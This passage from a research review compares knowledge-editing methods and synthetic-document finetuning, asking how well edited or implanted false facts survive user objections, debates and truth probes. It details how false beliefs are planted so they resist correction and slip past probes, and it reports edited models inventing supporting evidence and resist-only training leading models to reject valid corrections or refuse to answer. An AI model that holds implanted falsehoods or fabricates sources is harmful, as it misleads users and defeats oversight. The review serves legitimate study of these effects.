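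On Llama 2 7B, every method's score dropped sharply over the turns. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the scores for ROME and MEMIT stayed fairly high and almost constant. ICE and GRACE scored highest on the plain question but held up poorly when the user disagreed. So did LoRA, even though it trains new parameters. Changing the weights is therefore not enough to make an edit robust, and a method that fails on one model may do well on another.

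The results for ROME and MEMIT look much better than those in the doubting test. The newer models and the use of true edits may partly explain the difference. HalluEditBench's question is also easier, because the model is shown the new answer and only has to confirm it. In the doubting test, the model has to produce the answer itself after being told that it is wrong.

A model that tends to say "Yes" will also score well on a yes/no question. The benchmark has questions whose correct answer is "No", but uses them in a different test. Asking them after each contradiction would show whether the model had kept the fact or was just agreeing with the question. A "No" doesn't show that the model has gone back to Pierrepont Hill, because it may no longer favour any answer. The scores are percentages of all attempted edits, including those that failed at the start, so they aren't retention rates.

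GRACE may have done poorly mainly because its lookup failed, rather than because the model was persuaded. After a contradiction, the model's internal state may no longer resemble the one in the codebook, so the original model answers without the edit. GRACE had similar trouble with reworded questions, on which it did worse than no edit. A missed lookup could also explain why SERAC, an older method that uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns an edited fact, fell from 100% to 9.0% in Ma and colleagues' doubting test.

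### The missing comparison with unedited facts

Neither HalluEditBench's published results nor the doubting tests show how often the same models give up unedited facts. The difference between edited and unedited facts could be large. *Certainty robustness (2026)* told three unedited commercial models "You are wrong!" after they answered a set of questions. The retention rates below are calculated from its counts.

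| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers given up | Retention | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 92% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 77% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 29% | 11 |

A short message without any argument barely changed one model's answers but made another abandon most of its correct ones. If Llama 3 8B resists such messages, its ROME edits would seem robust for reasons unrelated to ROME. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model abandoned in-context facts when contradicted the same way. The ranking of methods within a model is therefore more informative than any single score.

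*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* compares edited models with an unedited model and with a model that has a similar amount of damage. Both comparisons would help here. The second matters after long runs of edits, because a badly damaged model might abandon an answer without being persuaded of anything. In that study, 1,000 successive AlphaEdit edits reduced Qwen2.5-7B to chance on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

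### Edited political stances on newer models

Cao and colleagues tested local edits more recently, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. They reversed the models' answers about politicians' positions, then challenged the new answer by describing the original one as well documented. This challenge is closer to an appeal to authority, though it doesn't cite a source.

A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2. A reply got 0 if it didn't clearly state the new answer, 1 if it stated it but the evidence was missing, unsourced or contradictory, and 2 if it stated it with supporting evidence. The table shows the average score on the plain question and after the challenge.

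| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.99 → 0.91 | 1.30 → 0.98 |
| LoRA | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.09 → 0.68 |
| FT-M | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.09 → 0.66 |
| ROME with evidence | 1.64 → 1.21 | 1.76 → 1.05 |
| FT-M with evidence | 1.90 → 0.67 | 1.90 → 0.65 |

After a single challenge, ROME lost only about 8% of its score on Llama 3.1 and 25% on Mistral, far less damage than the doubting prompts did to Llama 2. FT-M was again fragile. These average scores don't show how many edits survived, since 0.91 could mean that 91% of the replies scored 1 or that about 45% scored 2. Follow-up challenges in different words weakened the edits further.

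The last two rows come from a method that edits in supporting evidence along with the new answer. After an ordinary edit, the researchers ask the model for evidence supporting its new answer. They then edit the model again, with both the answer and this evidence as the target. The model edited this way to say that Kamala Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy kept its answer when challenged, quoting a supposed campaign statement and a website called KamalaFacts.com. Cao and colleagues warn that much of the evidence such models produce is fabricated.

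Supporting evidence helped ROME keep a higher score after the challenge, particularly on Llama 3.1. It helped FT-M much less. FT-M started at 1.90 on both models and ended close to where it had without the evidence, which suggests that a model given a supporting argument won't necessarily use it when a user objects.

### Why a fact in the prompt gives way

Suppose the prompt says that Dawkins wrote *Misery*, but the weights still favour King. At first, the prompt is the only text on the subject, and models are generally good at following text in their context. When a user writes that it was King, the context contains both claims, and the newer one agrees with the weights. A ROME edit should hold up better, because the edited layer still favours Dawkins after the user objects. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the order of the results.

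*Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought (2024)* argues that methods that look up a new fact and add it to the prompt seldom deal with conflicts between the prompt and the model's own memory, even though the model is often confident in the outdated answer.

A model probably doesn't stop using an in-context edit just because other text follows it. Youssef and colleagues marked in-context edits with special tokens, which they had trained to have the same effect as IKE's demonstrations. They then placed up to 100 other edits between the fact and the question. Even with all 100, the new answer was more probable than the original in at least 98.8% of cases, for both direct and reworded questions, in all four models. The training had included intervening edits like these. When it didn't, Llama 3's success on reworded questions fell from 99.4% to 80.3% at 100 edits. None of the added edits disputed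 the fact, and they didn't test a user who did.

How these tests present the fact may matter as much as its age. IKE puts the new answer and the objection in the same text, so one speaker can seem to have made a claim and then withdrawn it, and it would be sensible for the model to accept the correction. Yielding is even more natural with "Imagine that", because a request for the correct answer sounds like a request to stop imagining. In both cases the model may only have been complying with the prompt.

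IKE's demonstrations could even help the persuader, because they teach the model to take its answer from a statement in the prompt, and the persuader's message is also a statement in the prompt. Ma and colleagues warn that users can inject knowledge into the input this way. Their IKE prompts used 16 demonstrations and did about as badly as the bare "Imagine that" prompt, so the demonstrations gave no visible protection.

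### When a fact in the prompt might hold

Putting the operator's fact in a system prompt ought to help, because it separates the fact from the user's objection and developers often train chat models to give the operator's instructions priority. But none of the comparisons above used a system prompt, and in the debates run by Slocum and colleagues, system prompts also failed under pressure. Demonstrations in which a user objects and the model keeps its answer might also help. IKE's demonstrations cover rewording and unrelated facts, and include no examples of a dispute. Ma and colleagues suggest detecting doubtful questions when IKE is in use, which would let the operator treat them differently.

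More capable models can resist a user's false claims about information in the prompt if they can check that information. *Reclaim Evaluation (2026)* studied models that had the original source of a value in their prompt and could work the value out again. When a user confidently asserted a wrong value, two frontier models rejected it on every trial. When the researchers then pushed for four turns and added a fabricated source, the frontier models still resisted in 90% to 100% of cases, while an 8B model did so in 0% to 27%.

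The small model's result resembles those for IKE and ICE, which researchers have mostly tested on models of about that size. In-context facts may therefore be less fragile on frontier models than the published comparisons suggest. But the models in *Reclaim Evaluation* could recompute the disputed value from its source. A model has no such way to check who wrote *Misery*, and its own memory will support Stephen King rather than the edited answer.

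## Facts implanted by training on documents, tested in debate

A local edit or a line in a prompt gives a model little to draw on when a user objects. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on thousands of pages of background, so it ought to prepare the model better for an argument. Slocum and colleagues tested this by implanting 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, which is about ten times the size of most models in the tests above. They compared document training with system prompts and AlphaEdit, and had a second model argue against each fact.

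### Four classes of false fact

The researchers sorted the facts by how hard they expected each would be to implant. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends.

| Class | Facts | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | What really happened |
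| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The *Misery* edit is hard to classify. It doesn't violate any law of nature, but Stephen King's authorship of the novel is much better known than the result of a state referendum.

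The after-cutoff facts are the least informative about reversion, because the model has no original answer to return to. Even the unedited model often sided with the false version, which was usually that a surprising real event, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, never happened. Models also often declined to answer these questions (about 20% of the time after document training and 50% without it), and the scores exclude those refusals. The paper's appendix lists one of the five facts as an attack on two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025. That attack really happened, so the appendix may give the true version by mistake.

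### How the documents are made

The pipeline starts from a description of a world in which the fact is true. In the Kansas description, high turnout in rural counties leads to a 52–48% result, and the vote immediately triggers a six-week abortion ban. The description also contains invented details, including a suburban "Camden County" that doesn't exist in Kansas.

A language model lists types of document that might mention the fact to be implanted, then specific ideas for each type, and then writes documents of about 500 tokens each. One round of revision strengthened the implanted fact, but a second added nothing. The chat model then learns to predict the text word by word, as in pretraining, but it isn't trained to predict the tag in front of each synthetic document.

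The model learns the contents of the documents, but it also learns that such text follows the tag, so it is less likely to bring up the Kansas vote when somebody asks about careers in health policy. The training uses LoRA, the small added matrices mentioned earlier. The 40,000 documents for one fact total about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate with a small Claude model.

Implanting a fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and additional documents helped most with the egregious facts. Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to see which features mattered. Documents worked much better when they agreed with the world description and stated the fact plainly, while realism helped much less. Citing real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Even a notice at the top of every document, warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe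 something false, weakened only the egregious facts.

### The Kansas debate

Claude was instructed to point out contradictions, but each debate opened with a neutral question about the fact. In the printed transcripts, this question is one of the four turns, so Claude gets three challenges.

Most classes of fact implanted by training on documents held up through the debate, and the models often defended them with details from the world description. Models given the facts in a prompt often abandoned them. AlphaEdit also failed, but it had done badly even in tests without pressure.

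About 59% of Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but the document-trained model said it had passed with 52%. Claude replied that a margin that narrow could hardly have had such immediate legal consequences. The model answered that rural turnout had outweighed the suburbs, that courts had blocked the six-week ban before the vote, and that legal challenges were continuing. After Claude challenged it twice more, the model praised Claude's "meticulous analysis" but still said the amendment had passed.

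The prompted model gave the same opening answer and defended it at first. By its last reply, it was apologising for a narrative that "doesn't entirely add up". It never said that voters had rejected the amendment, so it had not reverted. A judge might also label such a reply ambiguous, and dropping ambiguous replies may make prompted facts look sturdier than they were.

Claude was not a very good persuader here. In the debate with the document-trained model, it never said in the printed messages that the amendment failed, though in the other debate it did suggest that the true result might have been different. Its main argument was also weak, because a simple majority of voters is enough to amend the Kansas constitution. It repeated the detail about Camden County instead of pointing out that there is no such place. Two of its three messages in each debate break off mid-sentence.

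Some of this probably follows from the instructions. A persuader who looks for contradictions in a story will struggle if another model has written and revised thousands of documents to keep that story consistent. A user who simply stated that the amendment lost by 59 to 41 would have tested the model's memory of the real vote more directly. One pair of transcripts can't show how good the other debates were, but it suggests that the average result reflects a fairly narrow kind of argument.

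### When the persuader brings evidence

In tests reported in the appendices, Slocum and colleagues also confronted the models with outside facts inconsistent with the implanted one. The document-trained models mostly kept the implanted fact and vaguely reconciled the two, often by saying that the matter required a nuanced understanding. Padding a question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference either.

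Authoritative evidence was far more effective than arguing or pointing out contradictions, in every form the researchers tried. They set up the model as an agent with a web search tool, asked it about the fact, and had the tool return a full description of the true world. This substantially reduced the share of answers that fitted the implanted fact. The same description had less effect when a user supplied it, and the least in a system prompt. When it came from a user, its effect grew as the user claimed more confidence and authority.

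This is the closest the study comes to an appeal to authority, but it isn't a pure one because the search result combines an impressive source with several paragraphs of detail. Still, the effect grew with the presenter's apparent authority even though the content stayed the same. During training, by contrast, the reputation of the sources in the documents had made no difference.

The same test also allows a rough comparison with facts learned in pretraining. When the researchers gave the unedited model a search result that described the false world, it often adopted the false fact in place of the true one it had learned. For most classes, this happened about as often as the document-trained model went back to the truth when the search result described the true world. Facts learned from documents therefore seem about as vulnerable to a web page as facts learned in pretraining. If anything,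 the comparison favours the document-trained facts, because the evidence against them was true. But evidence this strong may overturn almost any fact, in which case milder pressure could reveal a difference.

The debate test had no comparison in which Claude tried to persuade an unedited model that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Surviving the debate therefore doesn't show that an implanted fact resists persuasion as well as one learned in pretraining.

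The debate seems mild compared with the experiment that included the question about identical twins, in which an unedited Llama 3.3 70B kept only 17% of its correct answers after four turns. The gap probably comes from differences between the tests, since document training is unlikely to make false facts that much firmer than true ones learned in pretraining. In the twins experiment, the persuaders stated the opposite claim in every dialogue and asked for a yes or no, and many of the questions came from specialised subjects. Both studies started from the same model, so running both kinds of dialogue on both kinds of fact would settle whether the tests or the facts explain the gap.

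### Asking the model to doubt itself

A persuader can also tell the model to distrust what it has learned. Slocum and colleagues told the model in a system prompt that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught." This lowered the document-trained model's score slightly and the prompted model's substantially. On the Kansas question, the document-trained model answered that the amendment had passed "according to verified information", while the other two models answered that it had been defeated.

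The instruction is harder for a document-trained model to follow because the model must work out which of the many claims it has learned is false, whereas a prompted model has the suspicious claim in its prompt. A document-trained model may not find the false claim, so failing to identify it isn't quite the same as defending it.

Another test compared document-trained models with an unedited model told to pretend that the false fact was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions, but its score fell when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, and in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. In those scenarios, the document-trained model was much more likely to keep giving the false answer on subtle and before-cutoff facts. This is decent evidence that document-trained models are not merely complying, at least for those two classes of fact.

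The researchers also gave the models a passage containing the implanted fact and asked what was wrong with it. Document-trained models usually missed the error unless the fact was among the least plausible. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text. Telling a model that another model had written the passage made it somewhat more likely to find the error. A persuader might therefore do better by asking the model to check a friend's essay than by attacking the model's own answer.

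Longer reasoning did little. For this test the researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They lengthened that reasoning in four ways:

- by asking for up to 30 steps
- by asking for increasingly rigorous analysis
- by asking the model to imagine thinking for anything from five seconds to a working day
- by forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens

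Each time, they also told the model to look for contradictions and to question how reliable its knowledge was. None of the four consistently weakened the implanted facts, even when the model reasoned for around 1,200 tokens. Beyond that length, it mostly repeated itself. In one example, it acknowledged that baking cakes at 350°F is common advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F.

The reasoning traces help to explain this. The model switched between the false fact and the true one in at most 10% of cases. Once it had committed to one early on, it used the remaining steps to elaborate. The researchers suggest that current training gives models little reason to question firmly held facts. If so, the result reflects how Qwen3 reasons as much as it reflects document training, and a later model with better reasoning habits might make better use of the extra time.

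### Truth probes on implanted facts

A model could keep defending a fact while its internal state marks the fact as false. Researchers look for this with a truth probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. If h is the list of numbers that represents a statement's last token in one layer, the probe calculates

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on layer 35 of the 70B model, using 200 statements that had nothing to do with the implanted facts. These put real things into the right or wrong category, for example by calling a Colombian airline a company or a plant. The researchers then applied the probe to pairs of statements about each implanted fact. An implanted fact passed only if the probe called the new answer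 true and the original answer false, so a probe that guessed at random would pass it a quarter of the time.

Document-trained facts passed the probe at high rates in most classes, with the most egregious facts as the main exception, but so did prompted facts. Slocum and colleagues conclude from the pressure tests that prompting doesn't truly change what a model believes, though the probe alone would have suggested that it does. A model can therefore abandon a fact in debate even if that fact passes a standard probe, which makes the probe a poor substitute for the debate. When the researchers repeated the probing with the instruction to distrust recent training, pass rates fell more for prompted facts than for document-trained ones, in line with the models' behaviour in the pressure tests. The probe seems to measure how the model is treating a statement in the current context, which a persuader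 changes.

A stricter test is whether anything in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they hadn't touched. They included the implanted true facts so that a probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting synthetic training. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics at a time and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

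A probe can detect an implanted fact even if the model doesn't treat it as false. The researchers found that one such probe responded to signs of falsehood and hypothetical scenarios, but also to how ordinary or unusual a statement was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may partly have learned to detect their style.

### Why plausible facts hold better

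Plausibility predicted the outcome better than anything else the researchers measured about the facts. Before any training, they asked the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10, but these ratings predicted success only weakly. They also gave the model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and the probability it assigned to the false option was a better predictor. Across the 24 facts, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in most of the later scores (an r² near 0.6). With so few facts, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

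This fits the toy example with score margins. If the original answer starts far ahead, the same 40,000 documents leave the new answer with a smaller lead, and a persuader can reverse it sooner. Results from varying the number of different documents also fit. One egregious fact held that programmers routinely skip code below a comment that says "ignore below". Its score on direct questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000 documents, each repeated many times. Scores for more plausible facts barely fell with fewer documents.

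An implausible fact also gives the persuader more arguments, because it conflicts with more of what the model has learned. An inverse cube law of gravity would rule out stable planetary orbits, which its training data covers extensively, while little else would have to be different if Kansas had passed the amendment. The two explanations are hard to separate, because facts that contradict a lot of other knowledge also tend to start with low probabilities. Researchers could test them by implanting falsehoods about very famous facts that little else depends on, perhaps the authorship of *Misery*.

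The correlation is with the facts' scores, not with how far those scores fell during debate. An egregious fact that scored low after the debate may never have been implanted properly. A retention rate would show whether plausibility also makes an implanted fact more likely to withstand debate.

### What diverse documents may add

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document diversity by varying the number of distinct prompts used to generate a fixed total of 40,000 documents. The least diverse corpus contained only paraphrases of the world description. Models trained on it answered direct questions about as well as those trained on diverse documents, but they did much worse on indirect tests, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where an oven temperature of 450°F should affect how often the ovens need replacing.

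A debate resembles the indirect tests more than the direct question. The persuader brings up turnout, court rulings and campaign messages, and a model that has only learned to repeat the result may be unable to respond. This is an inference, because the published diversity results don't include the debate. The experiment would be easy to interpret because diversity barely affects the direct answers. Both kinds of model would start the debate with about the same facts, so any difference at the end would come from the debate.

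### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair test

AlphaEdit's poor results are weaker evidence against local edits than they appear. The method changes the answer to a question with one subject and one object, but here it had to implant a whole world description. Slocum and colleagues split each description into single-sentence claims and had Claude turn each claim into an edit. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the state, year and topic puts so much information in the subject that the representation AlphaEdit stores becomes noisy. Generating more edits per claim didn't consistently improve the results.

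The claims in the story may also have conflicted with each other inside the edited layers. Many of the claims about Kansas share a subject, so nearly the same key has to retrieve the margin, the turnout and the ban. The researchers didn't test for this conflict, but it would explain why AlphaEdit often installed one part of a story and not the others.

AlphaEdit had therefore implanted few facts before the debate began, so a low score afterwards can't show that persuasion removed them. Local edits have looked better on single facts, and ROME edits often survived an objection that made the model abandon the same fact when it was supplied in a prompt. Nobody appears to have run the reverse test, in which both methods implant a simple change of author and the same persuader then challenges each model.

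### Follow-up work

Sutradhar and Roger provide the closest thing to a replication. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents for each of 25 false facts and ran eight conversations per fact. Both of their fixed rebuttals appeal to authority; even the first, which asks whether the model is sure, mentions reliable sources. The document-trained facts held up better than facts put in the prompt of either an ordinary model or the model trained to accept whatever its prompt stated.

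This extends the result to a smaller model and to users who claim to have sources but don't quote them. Such a claim is much weaker evidence than a search result with the full story, so this doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that authoritative evidence works. The user began each conversation by quoting the false fact and asking whether it was accurate, which is easier for the model than producing the fact from memory. The score also counts facts that the model denied from the start as failures, so it isn't a retention rate. The work came from the same Anthropic fellowship programme as the original study and reused many of that study's tests, so a fully independent replication would still be useful.

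The same researchers found that models trained on documents about a single false fact also lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They tested this with 24 real entities and sets of fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented "Ondari River", which the original model told apart well. Some of the trained models' firmness under pressure may therefore come from a general weakness at recognising made-up things. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check whether the models that confuse the most entities also defend their implanted facts the longest.

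Document training also makes the implanted fact unusually prominent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined five of these facts, including the Kansas vote, and found that training biased the model's activations towards the implanted information. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how strongly the model held the fact. Most facts learned in pretraining are not this prominent. If prominence helps a fact survive a debate, an implanted fact could last as long as a pretraining fact, but for a different reason.

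Implanted facts don't always spread as far as they did in the bakery example. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. These documents concerned disputed social questions, where there may be no single fact to learn, so the results don't directly contradict the bakery example. But they suggest that a model that defends an implanted claim when asked about it directly may still reason from its old views one or two steps away. A patient user could exploit this by getting the model to state those views first and then asking how they fit with the implanted claim.

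## Training a model to hold or change its answer

Local edits and document training are meant to change particular facts. Developers can also train a model to change how it responds to disagreement about any fact. This could make an edited fact last longer without another edit, but also make a mistaken edit harder for a user to correct.

The usual method is preference training. The trainer takes a dialogue and two possible next replies, marks one as better, and adjusts the weights to favour it. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

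L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

x is the dialogue so far, y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is that probability before training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from where it started. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for truth or evidence, so what the model learns depends on which replies the trainer prefers.

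### Pairs from both kinds of dialogue

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) built their training pairs from arguments between two small models over trivia questions. Each model first answered alone, because the second to answer otherwise tended to copy the first. The models then took turns as persuader and listener. The persuader argued from logic, emotion or credibility, and the listener had instructions either to accept or to resist. Each instruction produced a separate reply, so every dialogue branched into a tree of up to four turns.

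A reply's score depends on its own answer and on what follows:

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′)

The first term is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers the replies that come directly after that reply. Suppose the persuader claims that Dawkins wrote *Misery*. "No, it was King" scores one point, plus two more if the next two replies also name King. "You're right, it was Dawkins" scores zero, plus perhaps one point if a later reply names King. With totals of 3 and 1, the first reply becomes the preferred one. If the listener had started with Dawkins and the persuader had argued for King, the same scoring would normally favour switching to King.

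The training data had more examples of resisting persuasion than of accepting it, so the researchers dropped some of the resisting examples to balance the two. They also trained separate copies of each model only to resist or only to accept. In half of the test dialogues, the other speaker argued against the model's right answer, and in the other half, that speaker corrected a wrong one.

| Model | Training | Kept a right answer | Switched to a right answer | Overall |
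|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Mixed | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | Mixed | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |

Models trained only to resist persuasion rejected most valid corrections. This is probably because every preferred reply in their training disagrees with the other speaker, so a model can lower its loss by always disagreeing, without comparing the two answers. Mixed training removes that shortcut because always disagreeing would be wrong for half of the examples.

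In one printed dialogue, the question is who scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final besides Geoff Hurst. When the other speaker gave the right answer, Martin Peters, and cited the match report, the resist-only model rejected this and described the goal as an own goal by a German player, while the model with mixed training changed its answer.

Resist-only training didn't even help the 70B model keep its right answers. Results varied widely between training runs, and in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer.

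Mixed training also helped in tests that the researchers hadn't used to build the pairs. When a user wrote "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the trained model's stayed at 73%. When a persuader made a logical case for misinformation, mixed training reduced the rate at which the model adopted it from 61% to 23%.

To see what made the trained 8B model switch, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicted each switch from six features. It was right 96% of the time, and did almost as well with only two of them, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own answer and to the other speaker's. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect. The trained model seems to choose whichever answer it finds more plausible, which works because plausible answers are more often right. (If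 the researchers read the probabilities after the argument, the link is less informative, since a model that has just been won over will already favour the other answer.)

### Holistic DPO

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* applies a later version, Holistic DPO, to Llama-3.1-8B. As in the paper's tests, the persuader in the training dialogues misleads the model when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong. At each turn, GPT-4o-mini writes an ideal reply, which refutes a misleading message or accepts a correction. This produces two preference pairs. In one, the ideal reply is preferred to the model's actual reply, and in the other, the correct option is the preferred answer when the tester then repeats the question.

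With three turns and seven kinds of message, each question yields 42 pairs. The full set has 48,332 examples, including one per question that rewards a correct first answer. A resist-only set of 25,610 examples leaves out the corrections. These counts imply that the model had answered 583 of the 1,124 training questions correctly and 541 incorrectly, so the two kinds of dialogue were nearly balanced.

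| Questions | Training | Right answers given up | Corrections accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% | −23 |
| | Resist only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1 |
| | Holistic | 14.0% | 70.3% | 56 |
| Knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2 |
| | Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 8 |
| | Holistic | 73.5% | 89.4% | 16 |

In the best-known result, accuracy on safety questions after misleading persuasion rose from 4.21% to 76.54% of all questions. Part of this rise came from higher accuracy before persuasion, which the training also raised, from 72% to 89%. Without that improvement, the final figure would have been about 62%. Retention of initially correct answers still rose sharply, from about 6% to 86%.

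The Holistic model accepted corrections on safety questions almost as often as before training (70.33%, compared with 71.65%), whereas resist-only training cut the rate to 1.22%. The Holistic model's figure is less precise, however, because it had only about 50 wrong answers left to correct.

On knowledge questions, accuracy after misleading persuasion rose only from 1.25% to 9.93%. This result is more relevant to edited facts than results on safety questions, because a model can often recognise the harmless option in a safety question from its content and learn to stay with it. It can't tell from the names "King" and "Dawkins" alone which one is correct.

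The amount of training matters as well as the mixture. With 40% of the resist-only data, the model gave up 24% of its right answers to knowledge questions and still accepted 50% of corrections. The gap between those rates, 26 points, is wider than the 16 points from the full Holistic set. On safety questions, training on a fifth of the Holistic data gave a gap of 62 points, compared with 56 for all of it. These figures appear to come from single training runs, so some of the differences may be noise. Still, most of the harm from resist-only training may come from training for too long.

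### Training on a model's own failures

Huang and colleagues used much less data. For each of six models, they collected cases where the model first answered correctly and then changed its answer under persuasion. They trained on 400 cases and kept 100 for testing. Each training example puts the question and one persuasive message in a single prompt. The target reply gives the right answer, names the persuader's tactic, dismisses the message as rhetoric and repeats the answer.

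In one example, the question is whether cradle cap can make a baby's hair fall out. The persuader asks the reader to imagine the relief of knowing the baby's hair is safe, but the target reply is still yes.

The table compares finetuning with a system prompt that instructed the model to maintain correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. It shows the share of initially correct answers that each model kept.

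| Model | No intervention | System prompt | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

After finetuning, GPT-4o-mini was almost fully resistant to persuasion, though most of that resistance came from the prompt alone. Finetuning raised Llama 3.3-70B's retention by only about 2 points on general knowledge and medical questions, and lowered it by about 2 points on questions about hate speech. Llama's only clear gain was 14 points on general knowledge when it also had to rate its confidence.

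Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may differ in their earlier preference training or in how well their architectures respond to light finetuning, and that 400 examples may be too few. They trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the other models with a different method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

Llama's architecture is unlikely to be the main obstacle. After resist-only DPO on about 64 times as many examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave up only 7% of its right answers to knowledge questions. The format may also have mattered, because each training example contained one message while the test lasted four turns.

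None of the training examples rewards changing an answer, and the researchers didn't test whether the finetuned models still accepted corrections. The 98.6% figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini became a better judge of arguments. It may now reject many corrections, given what resist-only training did to other models.

### Remedies on the editing side

Ma and colleagues tried to make edits more robust without training the model to handle persuasion. They tested four changes on 1,000 ROME edits from CounterFact, including the restated question and the longer text mentioned earlier. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer.

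| Change | Fill-in-the-blank question | After a related passage | Passage, with a pronoun for the subject | Under doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.6% | 21.0% | 16.9% |
| Longer, more varied text when computing the edit | 70.6% | 71.8% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| Edited model restates the question first | 41.7% | 62.1% | 45.2% | 75.5% |
| A separate model, GLM-4, restates it | 70.4% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 51.3% |
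| Edited model replaces pronouns | 66.7% | 62.6% | 36.8% | 16.9% |

Restating the question was the only change that helped when the user expressed doubt, presumably because the plain question triggers the edit again. Replacing pronouns made no difference in that case because the doubting prompts already name the subject. The edited model was bad at restating fill-in-the-blank questions, and this lowered its accuracy on them. GLM-4 avoided that problem and had the best average across all the tests, but it helped less under doubt.

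Like SAKE, this remedy leads the model back to the edited answer whether or not the user is right. CounterFact edits are deliberately false, so the 75.5% in the table are cases where the model kept a false answer after a user questioned it.

### Why edited facts are a harder case

Mixed training relies on models rating true answers as more plausible than false ones, on average. A weight edit makes the new answer more plausible whether or not it is true. After a strong edit that changes the author of *Misery* to Dawkins, a model with mixed training would probably rate Dawkins as more plausible than King, and so reject a user's correction to King. After a weak but correct update, the same model might return to the outdated answer. This is an inference from unedited models, but it follows directly from how the 8B model seemed to choose its answers.

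Nothing inside the model marks which facts somebody edited for a good reason, either. The truth probes that Slocum and colleagues trained don't identify these facts, because the probes needed labelled examples and missed the implanted facts dated after the model's knowledge cutoff. Many legitimate updates also date from after the cutoff.

The table gives a rough idea of the trade-off, using the knowledge results for Llama-3.1-8B. It estimates how many of 100 questions about edited facts the model would answer correctly after users dispute the edited answers. The estimate assumes that users always argue for the original answer, that the model responds to these disputes as it did to disputes about unedited facts, and that the original answer is true whenever the edit is false.

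| False edits among the 100 | No training | Resist only | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 86 | 33 |
| 50 | 51 | 54 | 58 |
| 90 | 89 | 22 | 83 |

On these assumptions, resist-only training beats Holistic training if fewer than about 47 of the disputed edits are false. An operator who trusts their edits might therefore choose resist-only training. But users probably dispute false answers more often than true ones, so false edits could be rare overall and still make up most of the disputed ones.

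### Firmness and openness to evidence

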